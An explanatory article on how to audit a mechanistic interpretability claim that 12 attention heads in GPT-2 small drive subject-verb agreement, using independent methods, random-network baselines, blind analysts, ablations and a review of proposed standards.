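The auditor picks three methods. Activation patching replaces the activation of one head at a time with that head's activation on a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, and records how much the model's preference changes. Weight analysis multiplies the model's weight matrices to find heads that could carry a noun's number to the verb. A learned mask gives every head a switch and trains the switches together to keep as few heads on as possible without changing the model's choices.

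| Method | What could mislead it | Which method would escape the error |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Some heads matter only in combination | Mask, because it judges heads together |
| Weight analysis | MLPs transform the information on its way to the verb | Patching and mask |
| Mask | Training finds heads that can do the task but normally don't | Patching and weight analysis |

Patching's weakness has already affected work on the IOI circuit, where several heads together suppress the repeated name but each has only a small effect alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast approximation of patching missed some of these heads when it kept only the highest-scoring connections.

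The check should also list the assumptions its methods share. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every pathway, patching does not activate dormant pathways, and the measure reflects the behaviour in question. The mask relies on much the same assumptions because it also changes activations. Weight analysis avoids the problem of dormant pathways.

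All three methods also assume that attention heads are the right place to look. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and testing circuits, to run six methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 top-scoring components with 15 heads from the published circuit. Three related gradient methods each included nine or ten of these heads. A method called CD-T included none, and 12 of its 15 components were MLPs. Yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, where 1 means as good as the full model. An auditor who examines only heads would miss a circuit like CD-T's, and so can't claim that heads matter more than MLPs.

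A method is not an independent check if nobody can fill in the last column of the table for it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one possible replacement, which ranks both heads and MLPs without patching, using gradient patterns that recur across paraphrases of a sentence.

### Settings from networks with known circuits

Each script needs a cut-off for which heads count. An analyst who chose the cut-offs on GPT-2 small could adjust them until the three lists matched. The auditor therefore fixes them using six small networks with known circuits, like those *InterpBench* provides. The cut-offs have to be relative because the networks differ in size. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check* suggests counting a head if patching it changes the measure by at least a tenth of the full model's value.

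The auditor uses five of the networks to choose the settings and the sixth to test them. The sixth should differ from the expected answer. If everyone expects a few heads in the late layers, a good sixth network does the task entirely in its MLPs, so the right answer is "no heads". Suppose patching and the mask return none, but weight analysis returns three. The auditor now knows that weight analysis can produce false positives and should be more suspicious of its longer list for GPT-2 small. If the auditor adjusted the settings until the three heads disappeared, the sixth network would no longer be an independent test.

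Two failures are common at this step. The first is testing the scripts on networks that are too similar. If all six have their circuits in the late layers, good scores don't show whether the scripts would find a circuit in other layers. The second is making a special allowance for one method, as when the mask returns only nine heads on GPT-2 small and its analyst lowers the cut-off until it returns 18. The EHT collaboration made a similar allowance for DIFMAP, but reported it. An auditor who needs to lower a cut-off should report the change, rerun the known networks with the lower cut-off, and count the extra false alarms.

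### Blind analysts and repeated runs

Three analysts now take one script each. They write their own sentences and don't share their lists until all three are final. A settings file dated after the first results is a sign that someone tuned a script after seeing its output.

Each analyst runs the script ten times, with new sentences, nouns or random seeds, and reports only the heads that appear in at least eight runs. Repetition matters because the same method can give different results across runs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, returned substantially different circuits when only the order of the heads within each layer changed. The circuits from a fast gradient method changed with the names in the IOI sentences.

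The analysts also run the same scripts on 20 copies of GPT-2 small with random weights, enough copies to test for chance results at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### Twelve heads in common

Patching returns 20 heads, weight analysis 25 and the mask 18. Twelve heads are on all three lists. If each method had picked its heads at random from the 144, the expected number in common would be

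$$144 \times \frac{20}{144} \times \frac{25}{144} \times \frac{18}{144} = \frac{20 \times 25 \times 18}{144^2} \approx 0.4$$

Twelve is nearly 30 times the number expected by chance, but that baseline is too low because no real method picks heads evenly from the whole model. Late heads act on the output more directly than early ones, so all three methods might favour the last four layers whatever the task. If they picked at random from only those 48 heads, they would have about 3.9 in common, which is nine times the original baseline, even though their picks would be unrelated to verbs.

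The auditor can use the random networks to measure such preferences directly, taking the top 20, 25 and 18 heads from each random copy to keep the same list lengths as before. Suppose the three lists from a copy share four heads on average and never more than seven. Twelve shared heads is then more than the architecture and the methods produce by themselves, though the comparison can't show which of the twelve would have appeared anyway.

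*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows the difference between beating chance and beating a random network. The study searched for 175 features in the activations of three language models, using a score on which guessing gives 0.5. Versions of the models with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, because similarities between input words survive random processing. A threshold just above 0.5 would therefore have been far too low. With the threshold at 0.75, two of the random models yielded no features and the third yielded 11.

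The lists also need comparing in pairs. The overlap in this table is the Jaccard index.

| Pair | Heads on both lists | Heads on at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and mask | 15 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Patching and weight analysis | 14 | 31 | 0.45 |
| Weight analysis and mask | 13 | 30 | 0.43 |

The two methods that change activations overlap the most. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5* sets a pass mark of 0.5 and counts only pairs of methods of different kinds. Here those are the two pairs that include weight analysis, and neither would pass. The average overlap across all three pairs is 0.51, just above the pass mark, so reporting only the average would hide the disagreement.

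Real lists may agree much less than these. Mechanistic Validity reports an overlap of about zero between heads chosen from the weights and heads chosen by a gradient method, and therefore calls the circuit claims for both verb agreement and IOI "underdetermined". For IOI, this conflicts with the estimate of 0.61 in the site's case study, and neither figure is safe to rely on until someone publishes the lists.

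### Switching off the shared and disputed heads

Besides the 12 shared heads, 21 others appear on one or two lists. A fourth person, who doesn't know which method chose which head, switches off each group in turn and tests the model on new sentences. The percentages are shares of the full model's preference for the right verb.

| Group | Heads | Preference left with the group off | Preference with only this group on |
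|---|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 12 | 35% | 62% |
| Patching, mask or both, but not weight analysis | 8 | 81% | 9% |
| Weight analysis and one other | 3 | 95% | 3% |
| Weight analysis only | 10 | 98% | 1% |
| Random heads from the same layers as the shared 12 (average) | 12 | 94% | 4% |

The 12 shared heads clearly matter, since switching them off does far more damage than switching off random heads from the same layers. A random comparison like this is worth running even when a circuit looks perfect. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for IOI in Gemma-2-2B that scored 1.00 on their patching test but did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size.

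But the original claim has failed. It required a circuit of at most 30 heads that produces at least 80 per cent of the preference on its own. The shared heads produce only 62 per cent, and all 33 heads together produce 84 per cent but exceed the limit. Someone could drop the four least useful heads and announce a circuit of 29, but that would be a new claim, chosen after seeing the results, and it would need testing on new sentences.

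The ten heads that only weight analysis chose look like false alarms, because removing them barely affects the model. But they could also be backups that take over when the main heads fail. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* recommends looking for an experiment on which the rival explanations predict different results. The auditor can switch off the 12 shared heads, then also switch off the ten. If the ten are false alarms, the preference should stay near 35 per cent. If it falls to, say, 18 per cent, some of the ten are probably backups, which patching one head at a time would miss.

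Two more interventions test the 12 shared heads. Mechanistic Validity warns, under *Alternative Exclusion*, that heads may be general-purpose hubs, so that switching them off would harm performance on any task. If switching off the 12 lowers the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences by 6 per cent, and switching off random heads lowers it by 5, the shared heads are probably not hubs. The auditor also repeats the main test using activations from sentences of the opposite grammatical number instead of average activations. The share that the 12 heads produce alone falls from 62 to 48 per cent, so the report should give both figures.

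As with the IOI circuit, these tests are partly circular, because patching and the mask also selected heads by intervening on the model. Testing on new sentences and switching off heads as a group both reduce the circularity.

### The claim that remains

The results support a statement like this:

*In GPT-2 small, on the kinds of sentence tested, the choice between "is" and "are" depends heavily on 12 attention heads. Switching them off removes about two thirds of the preference for the right verb. Alone they produce between 48 and 62 per cent of it, depending on what replaces the other heads. Some of another ten heads probably act as backups. The tests did not examine what the MLPs contribute.*

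The statement no longer includes the claim that the heads are enough to produce 80 per cent of the preference, because the shared heads fell short of that. Agreement between the methods strengthens the case for the 12 heads, but only to the extent that the methods are unlikely to share a flaw, and it cannot make up for the missing 38 per cent.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* would place this claim on the second of its five levels, "causally suggestive". To reach a level, a claim must meet every condition for that level and all lower ones, and the third level requires that the heads reproduce the behaviour on their own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a similar concern about wording. Its pilot study compared the strength of the language in 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the method behind each claim.

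### What the check costs

The check takes little compute on a model this small. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 small. Each took between 25 and 3,322 seconds, including two tests of the circuit, and five took 140 seconds or less. The check needs 30 runs per method, ten on the trained model and 20 on random copies. Three fast methods would need between 40 minutes and three and a half hours in total, while ACDC, the slowest, would need more than a day by itself.

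Larger models take longer, but the time increases less than proportionally with size. One gradient method took 86 seconds on GPT-2 small and 366 seconds on Phi-2, which has more than 20 times as many weights. The two runs used different tasks, however.

People's time costs more, at roughly 15 working days: three for each of the three analysts, two to write the claim and check the sentences, one to fix the settings, two for the interventions and one for the comparison. AI agents could reduce this. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that its developers tested on reproducing 16 recent interpretability papers. Among other things, they checked whether it ran real interventions when a claim was causal. But three copies of one system would tend to make the same mistakes, so at least one analyst should be a person or a different model.

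A researcher who only wants to know whether an idea is worth another week of work can use two methods of different kinds, switch off the heads that both methods identify, and compare the effect with that of switching off random heads. This takes a day or two. If switching off random heads does as much damage, the researcher can skip the remaining checks.

An engineer with a measurable goal may not need the check. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned only 30 per cent of each model's weights, selected either by circuit scores or at random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, random selection gave an accuracy 0.001 higher on average, which showed that circuit scores offered no average advantage without any check of the circuits. The full check is for claims that nobody can test directly, such as a claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users.

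### Existing proposals for standards

Several groups have proposed standards for interpretability experiments. The most formal, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), sets out axioms, or conditions that any explanation of a network should meet. The table compares it with four proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | What it requires | Does it require independent methods? |
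|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | A program that matches the network step by step | No |
| Lan and colleagues | Checks of the data, the measure, the baselines and the reproducibility of one experiment | No |
| Lin and Liu | A list of the assumptions behind each causal claim, with a test or possible refutation for each | No |
| Barez and colleagues | Scores for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability | No |
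| Mechanistic Validity | 27 criteria in five groups | Yes |

Palumbo and colleagues treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. Their first axiom compares the two after every step $i$:

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\alpha_i(t_{1\ldots i}(x)) = h_{1\ldots i}(\alpha_0(x))\bigr] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $t_{1\ldots i}$ is the first $i$ parts of the network, $h_{1\ldots i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the program, and $\alpha$ translates the network's values into the program's terms. The program may disagree with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The second axiom tests each step separately. The other two check that the output stays the same when matching steps of the program replace parts of the network, either from the start or one at a time.

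Testing the steps both together and separately is useful because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time. The checks are easy to run, and their results have error bars. If a program makes no errors on 200 test inputs, its true error rate is probably below 1.8 per cent.

The standard is demanding in a different way from the check on GPT-2 small, because it applies to a complete algorithm. A list of 12 heads couldn't be tested against it, since the list doesn't include what any head computes. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to small networks, one trained on modular addition and another on a logic problem with five variables. Two different programs could both satisfy the axioms, and the axioms don't require anyone to search for a second one.

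Lan and colleagues give a ten-step audit for activation patching. It includes varying the measure, the altered prompts and the random seeds, which would catch many of the failures described above, but every variation still uses activation patching. They also recommend tests on networks with known mechanisms and on randomised ones. They offer these checks as examples for researchers to debate and revise on a shared online platform, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. An earlier proposal, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests, which also judge one circuit at a time.

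Lin and Liu found that none of ten well-known papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders there read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly show whether a paper had such a section. The smaller audit is better evidence, even though one person did the coding and they chose the papers deliberately. Adding their proposal to any of the others would take little effort, and a written list of assumptions would show which second method is worth running.

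Only Mechanistic Validity requires different kinds of method to agree. It does not count two forms of ablation as independent, and it requires researchers to report disagreement as a finding. However, the site's report template passes a claim if any one pair of methods reaches an overlap of 0.5. Five methods make ten pairs, so a researcher who adds methods has more chances to pass. Another rule on the same page marks a claim as underdetermined if any pair of different kinds falls below 0.1, so the same results could both pass and be underdetermined. Requiring every pair of different kinds to reach 0.5 would remove the contradiction, and the 12 heads in GPT-2 small would then fail.
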